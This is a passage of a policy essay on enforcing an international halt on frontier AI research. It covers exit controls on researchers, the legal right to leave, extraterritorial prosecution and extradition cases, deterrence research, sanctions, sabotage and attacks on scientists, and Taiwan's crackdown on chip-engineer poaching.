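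In August 1972 the Soviet government also began to charge emigrants for their higher education, and the bill could equal several years' pay. In the decision rule, this charge raised M, and raised it more for more skilled emigrants. Yet Jewish emigration, which made up most departures at the time, grew from about 13,000 in 1971 to 32,000 in 1972 and 35,000 in 1973. The state was issuing more visas, which mattered more than the tax, and relatives and supporters abroad paid some of the bills. A host state could pay such a charge for its recruits as easily as it could replace their deferred pay.

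US Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded by proposing to withhold normal tariffs and government credits from communist countries that restricted emigration or charged more than a nominal fee for it. The Soviet Union stopped collecting its emigration tax in spring 1973, while Congress was still debating the proposal. After the proposal became law in January 1975, the Soviet Union rejected its trade agreement with the United States, and only about 13,000 Jews left that year. Emigration rose to about 51,000 in 1979 and fell below 1,000 in 1984, roughly in line with relations between the two governments. The threat of lost trade seems to have ended the tax, but the law did not secure a lasting right to leave.

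The episode would be awkward for an American government that wanted exit controls, because Congress wrote this law to punish such controls.

### Leaving sooner and staying away

People who expect a border to close may hurry to leave. About 19,000 East Germans left in June 1961, 30,000 in July and 47,000 in August, with most of the August group leaving before the Wall went up. Fear of being shut in was a large part of the reason, along with others such as food shortages and the forced collectivization of farms. The East German government closed the border overnight without announcing it beforehand.

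A state that makes law in public cannot introduce exit permits without warning. Even China published its September rules 46 days before they took effect. Suppose that 150 of the 5,000 researchers would leave over ten years if there were no exit controls, and that half of them leave as soon as parliament starts to debate a permit. If the permit then stops the other 75, it halves the total number of departures, but the host states receive five years' worth of recruits at once, while their skills are freshest. Signatories could reduce these early departures by scheduling the first retention payment for after the permit takes effect.

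Bloomberg's reports also raise the possibility that ambitious Chinese engineers will go abroad earlier in their careers. They have an incentive to, because officials add people to the list only after they have become important. No figures show that this has happened. If it did, it would harm a halt less than it would harm China's industry, since people who leave as students take little frontier experience with them.

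Controls can also deter return. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done well at bringing talent home, but that the trips home might now be "one way journeys". Researchers abroad will have noticed that the Manus founders lost their freedom to travel by going to Beijing. The rule on offences abroad also discourages return, because the ban starts only when the offender comes home. This would be a serious problem under a halt, because few emigrants would come back as witnesses if they expected never to travel again.

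The closest statistical evidence concerns a milder restriction, the non-compete agreement, which forbids an employee to join a competitor for some time after resigning. Michigan refused to enforce such agreements until 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform. In *Regional disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) tracked inventors' moves between states using the addresses on their successive patents, and compared Michigan with states that still did not enforce the agreements. After the repeal, Michigan's inventors became more likely to move to states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was strongest among those who had the most influential patents and worked with the most colleagues.

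The comparison is fairly convincing because nobody planned the change, so inventors could not have moved in anticipation of it. It still has weaknesses. Patents don't show the moves of people who stopped patenting, and Michigan's car industry was in trouble in those years. More importantly, an inventor who disliked the new rule could move to another state, which is what an exit control exists to prevent.

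The study is therefore better evidence about the ban on research than about the ban on travel. Like a non-compete, a halt prevents people from using their best skills at home but not elsewhere. If researchers respond as Michigan's inventors did, the halt will drive the most productive and best connected of them abroad, and exit controls would be a response to a problem the halt created.

### The right to leave

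Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, gives everyone the freedom to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this freedom only by law and only when necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. Any restriction must also be consistent with the treaty's other rights, such as equal treatment. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it is not bound by the article in the way a full party is.

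The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, explained the tests of necessity and proportionality in its General Comment No. 27 (1999). A restriction is necessary if it achieves its purpose and is the least intrusive way to do so. It is proportionate if the harm to the person does not outweigh the interest at stake, both in the law and in each official's decision. The committee said that a state fails these tests if it stops someone from leaving merely because he or she holds state secrets, an example that bears directly on AI.

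The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Russia had refused a passport to a man who had worked for a state aerospace bureau and knew secrets. The court saw little point in the refusal, because he could have passed on what he knew without leaving the country. The same reasoning applies to an AI researcher who can explain an algorithm in a video call. It applies less to tacit knowledge, which is harder to convey remotely, so a government defending a travel ban would do best to base its argument on tacit knowledge.

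Requiring exit permits for only a few hundred people would help the government show that the restriction was proportionate. If a court accepted that the danger was real, few interests could outweigh preventing human extinction. Necessity would be harder to show, because a judge would ask why chip controls, retention payments and criminal penalties were not enough, and the government would have to admit that it had hardly tried them.

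Errors would be another drawback of exit permits. Suppose 300 researchers each ask to travel four times a year, and one of them intends not to return. If officials wrongly refused 5 per cent of the 1,200 requests, they would block about 60 honest trips and might still approve the dishonest one. The blocked trips would include some for a family funeral or a job in another signatory country.

The permit would be more likely to pass the legal tests if it covered only travel to named host states, if officials had to show evidence that the person planned to do prohibited research there, and if each refusal lapsed after some months unless a judge renewed it. Those limits would also make the permit easier to evade. China's reported controls would probably fail the tests because the list is secret, officials add people for their importance rather than their conduct, and the controls extend to spouses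 and children who are not accused of anything.

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to leave any country. A state can suspend it in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and a government that believed superintelligence was about to kill everyone might argue that this qualified. But the UN Human Rights Committee expects emergency measures to be temporary, and a halt might last for decades.

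### What a democracy could do

American law already gives the government some power over who leaves the country. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court treated travel abroad as part of the liberty the Constitution protects. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), it struck down a law denying passports to all members of communist organisations, because the law ignored what individual members knew or intended. But in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the court let the State Department revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. The department may do so when a person's activities abroad are likely to seriously damage national security or foreign policy.

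On these precedents, officials could probably take the passport of a researcher who had accepted a job in a host state's secret laboratory. A rule denying passports to everyone on a frontier model's credit list would look much more like the law in *Aptheker*. The government can also make all passports invalid for a particular country, as it did for North Korea in 2017, but the statute allows this only for war, armed hostilities or imminent danger to travellers. Congress would have to amend it to cover host states of AI research. German law is broader in one respect, because it lets officials refuse someone a passport, or stop them at the border, if they endanger the country's security or other important interests. Some democracies also limit where chip engineers may travel or work.

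Passport powers are of little use against people with another nationality, and many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. However, American regulations let officials stop non-citizens from leaving if their departure would harm the national interest. The government used similar powers against Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. He had lived in the United States for 15 years when the government withdrew his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The government's suspicion gave him a reason to leave, but when he tried, it held him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955, during negotiations over Americans imprisoned in China, and still went on to lead China's missile programme.

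### The objection about repression

Many people would object to exit controls even if they worked. A government that decides who may leave can use the power against journalists, political opponents or anyone whose family it wants to pressure. Soviet officials refused visas on secrecy grounds to people who had not seen a secret document in years. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian says that China can adjust vague terms such as security as it likes, and that outsiders will learn their meaning only from cases. China's AI controls began as advice to leading researchers and within about 18 months included limits on their children.

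A halt could make this worse by giving exit controls international approval. Other governments would find it hard to criticise China for holding researchers if the agreement depended on those researchers staying in the country. Exit controls would also discourage people from reporting violations, and the halt depends on such reports.

The MIRI paper partly answers objections to these restrictions. It proposes safeguards against political misuse and argues that without limits on research, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. On this view, narrow restrictions on a few thousand specialists now would spare everyone else much more intrusive ones later.

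That argument supports the research ban better than it supports exit controls. The draft does not require exit controls, and it forbids them only for informers. A signatory suspected of letting its experts leave would have an incentive to introduce them. The treaty could require each state to publish how many people it stops from leaving, on what grounds and for how long, and to let a judge hear every case. China, without which the agreement cannot begin, would then have to disclose a list that it has never acknowledged.

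## Penalties for work abroad and pressure on host states

Exit permits cannot stop researchers who have already settled in a host state. The home state can still make their work a crime and arrest them if they travel, or it can put pressure on the host state. In the decision rule, criminal law raises the chance (p) and size (S) of a penalty. Pressure on the host state mostly lowers the pay (W_a) and research (R_a) that the host can offer.

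### How far a state's law reaches

International law lets a state make rules for its citizens wherever they live, but its police may not arrest anyone on another state's territory without that state's permission. American sanctions on North Korea, for example, cover "United States persons", including citizens living abroad. They need a Treasury licence to export goods, services or technology to North Korea, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2022 press release *United States Citizen Who Conspired To Assist North Korea In Evading Sanctions*. China's Criminal Law also covers citizens abroad, although prosecutors may overlook offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. A signatory could pass a similar law against doing prohibited research for a host state.

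Governments can also require licences for sharing technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues point to the American rule on "deemed exports", under which telling a foreigner about a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even within the United States. The separate International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology and help in designing or operating it. The government used ITAR to restrict cryptography until 1996, and other rules limit what Americans may do in Chinese chip plants. A signatory could add methods for training general-purpose AI to the technologies it controls in this way.

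Ideas that nobody has had yet are harder to license. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. American courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar rule for AI would affect far more people, so someone would probably challenge it quickly.

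Another weakness of laws based on citizenship is that researchers can change theirs. The home state can still punish them for what they did as citizens, but it has a much weaker claim over work they begin afterwards. A host state can make the change easy. Since 2021, for example, officials in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have been able to nominate foreign scientists for citizenship. A Chinese citizen who settles abroad and takes another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one.

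Many researchers in American laboratories have never been American citizens. If India stayed outside the agreement and an Indian researcher left California for a laboratory in Bangalore, American law might cover the methods she took with her but would have little control over her later discoveries. Treating the pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, as Scher and colleagues suggest considering, could make nationality irrelevant. However, they refer to the statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor China has joined.

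A home state that cannot reach a researcher abroad may still be able to take the researcher's property. It could freeze bank accounts, seize a house and withhold any deferred retention pay. These penalties have little effect on young researchers with few assets or people who moved their money before leaving, and a rich host state could compensate researchers for their losses.

Losing a security clearance hurts people whose careers depend on government work, but most AI researchers have no clearance to lose. A signatory could create an equivalent by licensing researchers to use large monitored clusters and withdrawing the licence for life from anyone who broke the rules. This would worry few people except those who hoped to come back.

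### Extradition

A home state usually cannot put an emigrant on trial unless the host state hands him or her over. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning the act must be a crime in both countries. A host state that had never banned AI research would have no matching offence, and one that was funding the research would refuse anyway. Many states also do not extradite their own citizens, so gaining the host's citizenship could protect a researcher from extradition as well as from some of the home state's laws. The United States and China have no extradition treaty with each other.

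Extradition is uncertain even between friendly countries. Willkie (2025), a law firm's digest, describes a Spanish ruling on a defendant wanted in the United States. The court found that the alleged acts amounted to bribery, money laundering and fraud or embezzlement under Spanish law. But it refused extradition on several conspiracy charges, largely because the American evidence did not establish conspiracy as Spain defines it.

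Spain also had difficulty extraditing Christopher Ahn, a former US Marine whom it wanted to try over a 2019 raid on the North Korean embassy in Madrid. The *Order Granting Habeas Corpus* (2026) records that in January 2023 the American court asked whether the case met the dual criminality requirement, given the hostilities between the United States and North Korea. According to Whale Hunting (2026), the judge blocked the extradition on 31 March 2026, partly on dual criminality grounds, after seven years of proceedings.

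Signatories could remove much of this uncertainty among themselves. The treaty could define one offence, oblige every signatory to adopt it, and require each to extradite or prosecute suspects found on its territory. The conventions on hijacking and torture contain duties of this kind. If nearly every country had signed, a researcher wanted by one signatory could not safely visit family, attend a conference or change planes outside the host state and the few countries friendly to it. These limits would be a burden even to someone with almost no chance of arrest, and would act like an increase in M in the decision rule.

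### Three prosecutions

American prosecutors have already pursued people who took sensitive skills to foreign governments. Three of these cases resemble what a signatory might face.

| Defendants | Conduct | Arrest or charges | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke | Hacking services for the UAE, December 2015 to November 2019 | September 2021 | $1.685 million in payments; prosecution deferred for three years |
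| Virgil Griffith | Cryptocurrency talks in Pyongyang, April 2019 | November 2019 | 63 months in prison, later cut by seven; $100,000 fine |
| Daniel Duggan | Alleged training of Chinese pilots, 2009 to 2012 | October 2022 | In custody in Australia; no trial |

Baier, Adams and Gericke had served in the US military or intelligence agencies. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) describes how the UAE hired an American contractor, CyberPoint, in 2009 to help build its cyber programmes. CyberPoint had a State Department licence and employed more than a dozen former US intelligence staff. In late 2015 a UAE company, DarkMatter, took over the project. CyberPoint warned the three men that they would need a new licence, but they went to work for DarkMatter without one. They helped the company obtain and use tools that could break into a phone without its owner doing anything.

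Unhappy employees, campaign groups and journalists began to expose the project in 2017. Prosecutors charged the three with conspiring to break arms export law and to commit computer fraud, but agreed to drop the charges if they kept to certain terms for three years. Baier forfeited $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, according to Zetter's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program*. They also gave up their security clearances and accepted limits on future jobs.

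Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, call this extraordinarily lenient. They suggest that the government would have struggled to prove the men knew they were breaking the law, since some of the troubling work had begun under CyberPoint's licence and many other Americans had done similar things without being charged. A signatory could avoid the problem of proving knowledge by telling each frontier researcher in writing what the law forbids. After the case, Congress restricted the foreign work that former intelligence staff may do, initially for 30 months after they leave. A signatory could impose a similar limit on former frontier developers.

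According to NDTV, the $1.685 million equalled what the men had earned from the UAE. Having to give back the pay is a weak deterrent when detection is uncertain. In the invented example, the host state pays the researcher $3 million, and leaving is worth 3.5 before any penalty, compared with 1.5 for staying. A penalty of 3, equal to the pay, would keep the researcher at home only if the chance of punishment exceeded two-thirds.

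Griffith's case moved much faster. An American cryptocurrency expert who had worked for the Ethereum Foundation, he was planning by 2018 to help North Korea build cryptocurrency infrastructure. The State Department refused him permission to visit, but he went anyway and gave talks in Pyongyang explaining how the technology could help evade sanctions. He then tried to recruit other Americans. His request for permission had made him easy to detect, and police in Singapore assisted the investigation. American agents arrested him in the United States seven months after the talks.

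The offence carried up to 20 years in prison. Van Voris (2022) reports that officials, colleagues and relatives had tried to dissuade Griffith, who told the judge that he "arrogantly and erroneously" thought he knew better. A researcher convinced that superintelligence will save lives might dismiss warnings in the same way. New sentencing guidelines later took seven months off Griffith's term (Smith, *US crypto guru who helped North Korea evade sanctions gets reduced sentence*). Prosecutors also accused a Spanish citizen, Alejandro Cao de Benós, of working with him. Spanish police arrested Cao de Benós in late 2023 but soon released him, and he argued that the alleged offence did not exist in Spain (Catalan News, *Catalan on FBI most wanted list over North Korea links arrested*, 2023).

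Duggan's case has lasted longest. He served in the US Marines for 12 years, moved to Australia in 2002 and gave up his American citizenship when he became an Australian in January 2012. Prosecutors allege that he trained Chinese military pilots at a South African flight school and received about A$88,000 in nine payments, according to CBS News' *Former U.S. Marine pilot accused of training Chinese aviators loses extradition appeal* (2026). Duggan denies the charges, three of which each carry up to 20 years in prison. His change of nationality did not end the case, because much of the alleged conduct took place while he was still an American citizen.

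Investigators found Duggan through his emails to Su Bin, a recruiter whom an American court later convicted of hacking defence contractors. They could not arrest him while he lived in China, but Australian police did so in October 2022, shortly after he returned. His lawyers argued that his conduct had not been a crime in Australia, but in April 2026 a judge held that Australian law did not require that for this request, according to Baird Maritime's *Former US Marine pilot accused of training Chinese military loses extradition appeal*. On 4 December a court stopped his removal while he was at Sydney airport. His lawyers claimed that the government had missed a 60-day deadline, according to The Straits Times' *US extradition of ex-Marine accused of training Chinese pilots halted* (2026), and the court set a hearing for 11 December.

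The American indictment stayed sealed until after Duggan's arrest, so for years it could not have deterred other pilots. But publishing it would have warned Duggan to stay in China. A signatory would face the same choice between deterring others and arresting the accused whenever it charged a researcher who was abroad. Other countries had no clear offence with which to charge such pilots. In 2022 British officials said that up to 30 former military pilots had gone to train Chinese forces, and that recruiting them broke no British law.

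Routine monitoring does not seem to have provided the first lead in any of the three cases. Almost six years passed between the start of the conduct charged in the UAE case and the settlement. Such delays would be a serious problem under a halt, because by most estimates ordinary algorithmic progress would close the hundredfold gap between a banned training run and an unrestricted one in less time. Late convictions could still discourage the next group of emigrants, but the first group might already have finished its work.

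### What deters people

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on whether threats of punishment prevent crime. His main conclusion, according to the US National Institute of Justice's summary *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), is that the chance of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin argues more precisely that the certainty of apprehension is what counts, whatever happens afterwards.

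He relies on five studies of the threat of prison:

- In an experiment on people who owed court fines, the threat of immediate jail made many more of them pay, even when the stay would be short.
- California's "three strikes" law threatens 25 years or more for a third serious offence. Arrests were about 20 per cent lower among people with two strikes than among similar people with one.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide.
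- Florida offenders did not clearly commit fewer crimes when they turned 18 and faced adult courts.
- A national survey of young men found that they saw a higher risk of jail for car theft once they reached adulthood, by 5.2 percentage points, but it found no convincing evidence that they changed their behaviour.

Nagin infers that the first months of a sentence deter people much more than extra years on a long one. The decision rule doesn't reflect this because it multiplies the chance of punishment, p, by the penalty, S. In the invented example, doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 had the same effect as doubling S from 10 to 20. The evidence suggests that a government would deter more people by improving detection than by turning a ten-year sentence into a twenty-year one.

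Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters for deterrence. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks it second, behind likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin notes that its effect is hard to measure and unclear even in theory, since someone facing prison might prefer to get it over with. Under a halt, speed also matters because an arrest can interrupt the work.

These studies mostly concern theft, violence and unpaid fines, so they may understate how strongly AI researchers would respond to penalties. NIJ suggests that severe penalties fail to deter partly because offenders know little about them, whereas researchers would probably read the law or hire a lawyer. Researchers also have more to lose. Nagin thinks much of the fear of arrest comes from its informal consequences, such as the disapproval of friends and the loss of a job. A respected scientist in California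 might fear those consequences more than a short prison term.

Criminal law would probably deter covert research at home fairly well, including remote work for a foreign employer. It would probably have much less effect on scientists who have already moved to a laboratory abroad, where colleagues would approve of the work and the local police would have no reason to interfere.

### Would a ban cut research to 1 to 10 per cent?

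Scher estimates that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. He reasons that people and companies usually obey the law, that banned research would carry a stigma, and that investors would withdraw their money. He cites Nagin's 2013 review to support the first point.

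That review cannot support a figure as large as 90 to 99 per cent. Four of Nagin's five studies concern heavier penalties for crime, and the biggest effect among those four was a fall of about 20 per cent in arrests. But those studies measured the effect of heavier penalties for acts that were already illegal. Banning a legal activity is a much bigger change, because law-abiding people stop as well.

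American Prohibition offers a rough comparison. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level when the ban began, then recovered to between 60 and 70 per cent over the next several years. Frontier AI research should fall further than drinking did, because it needs expensive equipment and large organisations, and a listed company cannot secretly employ a thousand people to break the law. But the recovery in drinking suggests that a ban on research may also work best in its first year.

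If research effort is proportional to the number of researchers and the resources each has, a fifth of researchers continuing in secret with half their previous resources would produce 10 per cent of the previous effort. A tenth of the researchers with a tenth of the resources would produce 1 per cent. Scher's range is therefore plausible within signatory states, even if quite a few researchers ignored the ban.

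It looks less secure for the world as a whole, because the research would remain legal in host states. Suppose that non-signatories did a share h of frontier research before the agreement, that signatories' effort falls to a fraction c, and that effort in the host states changes by a factor g. The remaining effort is then

(1 − h)c + hg

If h is 5 per cent, c is 1 per cent and the hosts continue as before, about 6 per cent of the original effort remains. If emigrants and money double the hosts' effort, the total rises to about 11 per cent, which is outside Scher's range.

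The location of the remaining effort also matters. Top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so if effort fell in proportion to the number of people, the remaining 1 to 10 per cent would be 50 to 500 people. Five hundred people working alone at home might achieve little, but 150 of them in one well-equipped laboratory could be enough to start a frontier project.

### Sanctions on host states

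Most of these laws depend on the host state's consent, so signatories would also try to change the host's behaviour. MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services developed in non-signatory states, limiting those states' supplies for making AI hardware, and restricting trade with them more broadly. Signatories could also deny visas to students from the host state who want to take relevant courses, as a 2012 American law does to Iranians who want to prepare for careers in their country's nuclear or energy industry. Denying visas to all the host's residents would be less sensible, because it would shut out emigrants who wanted to leave and give evidence.

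MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with states that seek dangerous technology, but North Korea is a discouraging example. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and tested its first bomb almost 21 years later. Sanctions explain little of that delay, since the UN imposed its first major sanctions after the test. A 1994 deal contributed more, because North Korea stopped producing plutonium at its main site for about eight years in return for fuel oil and promised reactors.

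North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests under UN sanctions, the last in 2017. By then the Security Council had banned most of its important exports. Its sales to China, by far its largest customer, fell by nearly 90 per cent in 2018, but it kept its weapons. In 2024 a Russian veto ended the expert panel that had monitored the sanctions. Even if the United States and China agreed on sanctions against an AI host state, Russia, Britain or France could veto them in the Security Council.

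Sanctions contributed to Iran's agreement to limit its nuclear programme. The UN imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, and American and European sanctions cut deeply into Iran's oil exports from 2012. Iran accepted an interim deal in November 2013 and a fuller one in 2015, under which it reduced its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. In return, the other governments offered to lift sanctions and let Iran keep some enrichment. After the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, Iran began expanding its enrichment again, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

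The seven years between the first UN sanctions and the interim deal would be too long for a halt, because a host state with 1,000 H100 chips could complete a banned training run in about a month. Sanctions are more useful before a state becomes a serious host, when it still wants chips and has not yet promised much to its new recruits. Signatories should also say what the host must do to end the sanctions. For instance, they could let it keep its chips for permitted uses if it accepted inspectors and closed the laboratory.

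### Sabotage and strikes

If other measures failed, Article XII of the draft agreement would let a signatory sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware and facilities. The signatory could act alone and without prior approval, but it would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards. Other signatories would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind a host state outside the agreement, which might have nuclear weapons.

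The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Some governments believe that the right extends to attacks about to happen, but training a dangerous model would be hard to count as one. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of states that have not signed it.

Attacks on Iranian equipment delayed the country's nuclear programme but did not end it. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed perhaps 1,000 centrifuges around 2010. Iran, which made its own centrifuges, replaced them. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, damaging important buildings. Iran soon suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched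 to 60 per cent.

An attack on AI chips might have a longer effect because a host state, unlike Iran, could not make replacements. Destroying 10,000 chips in one data centre could set the state back for years if export controls held. But the state might then spread its remaining chips among clusters too small to find, and its researchers would still have their code, results and experience.

### Attacks on scientists

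Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists, most of them with bombs attached to or placed near their cars. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation a few months later. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli officials considered the leader of Iran's earlier nuclear weapons work, died in an ambush in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel for the killings, and Israel did not officially accept responsibility at the time. Israel openly killed a much larger group, including Abbasi, during its attack in June 2025. Its ambassador to France said Israel had killed at least 14 scientists and set Iran's nuclear programme back by a number of years.

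Nobody can separate the effect of these deaths from that of the sabotage, sanctions and air strikes of the same years. There is little public evidence that the earlier killings stopped the work. Iran had fewer than 9,000 centrifuges installed in early 2010 and about 19,000 by late 2013. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring higher enrichment and threatening to restrict inspections. The killings may still have frightened some people away from the field or slowed weapons design, which is harder for outsiders to observe than enrichment.

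The history of bomb design suggests that such losses do the most harm to a small programme whose members have not yet passed on their skills. A new AI laboratory with a few experienced emigrants might be in that position, at least until they had trained others or AI systems could do their work. Fear could also deter recruits. But the host state would guard the survivors, which would make it harder for them to defect or report what they knew.

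Outside an armed conflict, a state that secretly kills a scientist abroad violates the host country's sovereignty and the victim's right to life. In war, civilians are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross treated weapons research as generally too indirect to remove that protection, although some experts it consulted doubted this for people as important as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. An AI researcher working in peacetime on a project that is legal where they live would have a much stronger claim to protection.

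Justifying such a killing as a way to prevent human extinction requires confidence that this person's work would lead to superintelligence, that nobody else would replace him or her, and that destroying the chips would not be enough. Intelligence agencies could rarely establish all three, and a dead suspect cannot correct their mistakes. Iranian officials described Darioush Rezaeinejad, whom gunmen shot in 2011, as an electrical engineering student, while other accounts linked him to work on detonators. If the United States and China claimed a right to kill foreign AI researchers, other states could claim the same right to kill American and Chinese ones.

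Article XII of the draft agreement lists equipment and places as targets, but not people. However, it introduces its list of permitted measures with "such as", so the list is not exhaustive, and it requires signatories to minimise harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". A strike on a laboratory during working hours could therefore kill the researchers inside without clearly breaking the agreement. An explicit ban on targeting researchers, and a duty to warn them before a strike where possible, would close most of that gap.

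## Chip engineers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

The chip industry is the closest test of whether democracies can keep experts from working for a well-funded rival. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States each lead some part of chip-making, and China has long hired engineers from all of them. These governments have responded with raids, prison sentences and limits on travel and work. None of them has banned chip research, so their engineers can keep doing the work they like at home, which many AI researchers could not do under a halt. But China is a far richer and better-equipped employer than any country likely to host AI researchers would be if China and the United States had both signed the agreement.

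### Watching companies or watching people

An AI researcher can test a new training method on a handful of chips, but an engineer with a better way to make transistors needs a factory to test it. Very few companies can build the machines inside that factory. The most important is the EUV machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells it, for about $250 million. Scher and colleagues write that TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, makes most AI chips using a process that probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need.

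Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring chip companies instead of individual engineers. An inspector who sees the orders and deliveries of a few firms would learn about most new factories. Under Article VI of the draft agreement, even sales of chip-making equipment between signatories would need the consensus of the Executive Council. The main chip companies employ about a million people, so Scher and colleagues would monitor individuals only if states were willing to pay for it.

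But company monitoring does not cover engineers who resign or retire, even though they still know how the machines work. China's recruiters have sought out such people.

### The laws and the number of cases

| Place | Conduct | Penalty | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Running a Chinese company without approval | Up to 3 years in prison | 166 completed investigations in six years |
| Taiwan | Taking core technology secrets for a foreign organisation | 5 to 12 years | 67 China-related trade-secret investigations, under all laws, in the same period |
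| South Korea | Leaking a national core technology abroad | At least 3 years, and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won | 27 overseas leaks of all kinds of technology found by police in 2024 |
| United States | Supporting advanced Chinese chip plants without a licence | Up to 20 years | No well-known prosecution of an engineer |
| Netherlands | Giving technical help that breaks sanctions | 3 years in one case | A former ASML engineer who helped Russia, sentenced in 2025 |

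None of these governments seems to have published data over time showing whether fewer engineers now leave. The number of cases depends on how hard investigators look as well as on how many people break the law.

### Taiwan's raids on recruiters

Taiwan has the most to lose, with 92 per cent of the world's most advanced chip-making capacity, according to Taipei Times (2022). In 2019 a Taiwanese business magazine reported that more than 3,000 chip engineers had gone to mainland Chinese companies, equal to roughly 7.5 per cent of the about 40,000 people then working in Taiwanese chip research and development. If the same share of the 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies left, 375 people would go, more than twice the 150 who might be able to start a frontier project.

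Taiwan has no general ban on engineers moving to China to work for a company there. A 2022 amendment requires people working on core technologies with substantial government funding to get permission before visiting China, and this requirement can last for three years after they stop that work. Violators can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million. The list of core technologies includes chip-making processes of 14 nanometres or finer. (A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same space.) Because the travel rule depends on government funding, it does not automatically cover an engineer whose employer pays for all the research.

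The authorities have concentrated on recruiters inside Taiwan. The Investigation Bureau, which resembles the American FBI, set up a task force in late 2020, and its methods have changed little since. In May 2022 agents raided ten companies and called in nearly 70 people, Taiwan News reported. StratNews Global's *Taiwan Probes Chinese Firms For Tech Talent Poaching* describes a larger operation in summer 2025, which covered 16 companies and 70 locations. The Straits Times' *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high-tech talent* describes one of about the same size in July and August 2026, in which 330 agents searched 64 locations and questioned 114 people.

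The recruiters usually pretend not to be Chinese. Some register a shell company in a third country, while others open an office without permission. Prosecutors said the companies had promised high salaries, especially to people working in the science park at Hsinchu, where TSMC is based (Liao, Weng and Pan, 2026, *Prosecutors probe China talent poaching*). In 2025 the bureau named SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, as a suspect (Fidelity, *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*).

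Gear Live (2026) relays figures that the bureau gave to the news site Rest of World. The bureau had completed 166 investigations of companies suspected of hiding Chinese ties. Rest of World found court records for 36 of these cases, all of which had ended in convictions. Thirty-three of the companies did research or designed chips. The outcome of the other 130 cases is unclear, so the true conviction rate could be much lower than 100 per cent.

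These convictions were for running a business without approval, which is much easier to prove than the theft of a secret. A prosecutor has to show who owned the company and what it did, but not what any engineer told it. A signatory could similarly ban unlicensed recruitment for host states, which would leave evidence such as contracts and payments even if nobody disclosed an algorithm. The law would not reach a recruiter who stayed abroad and had a former colleague approach the researcher.

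Raids also do not seem to have discouraged other recruiters for long. The bureau had looked into about 100 Chinese companies by April 2022, and it was still finding groups of 11 to 17 to search in 2025 and 2026. The bureau may have become better at finding them, but if the raids had made recruitment in Taiwan too risky, the later searches would probably have found fewer companies.

Taiwan now punishes people who steal secrets much more harshly. Winston & Strawn's *Taiwan's MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching* (2022) describes how the legislature stiffened the penalties shortly before the raids in May 2022. In April 2026 a court used the amended National Security Act to sentence a former TSMC engineer to ten years. He had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, and obtained TSMC secrets to help it win orders. *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron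 engineer to 10 years* reports that three other former TSMC workers received two to six years. The court also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary NT$150 million.

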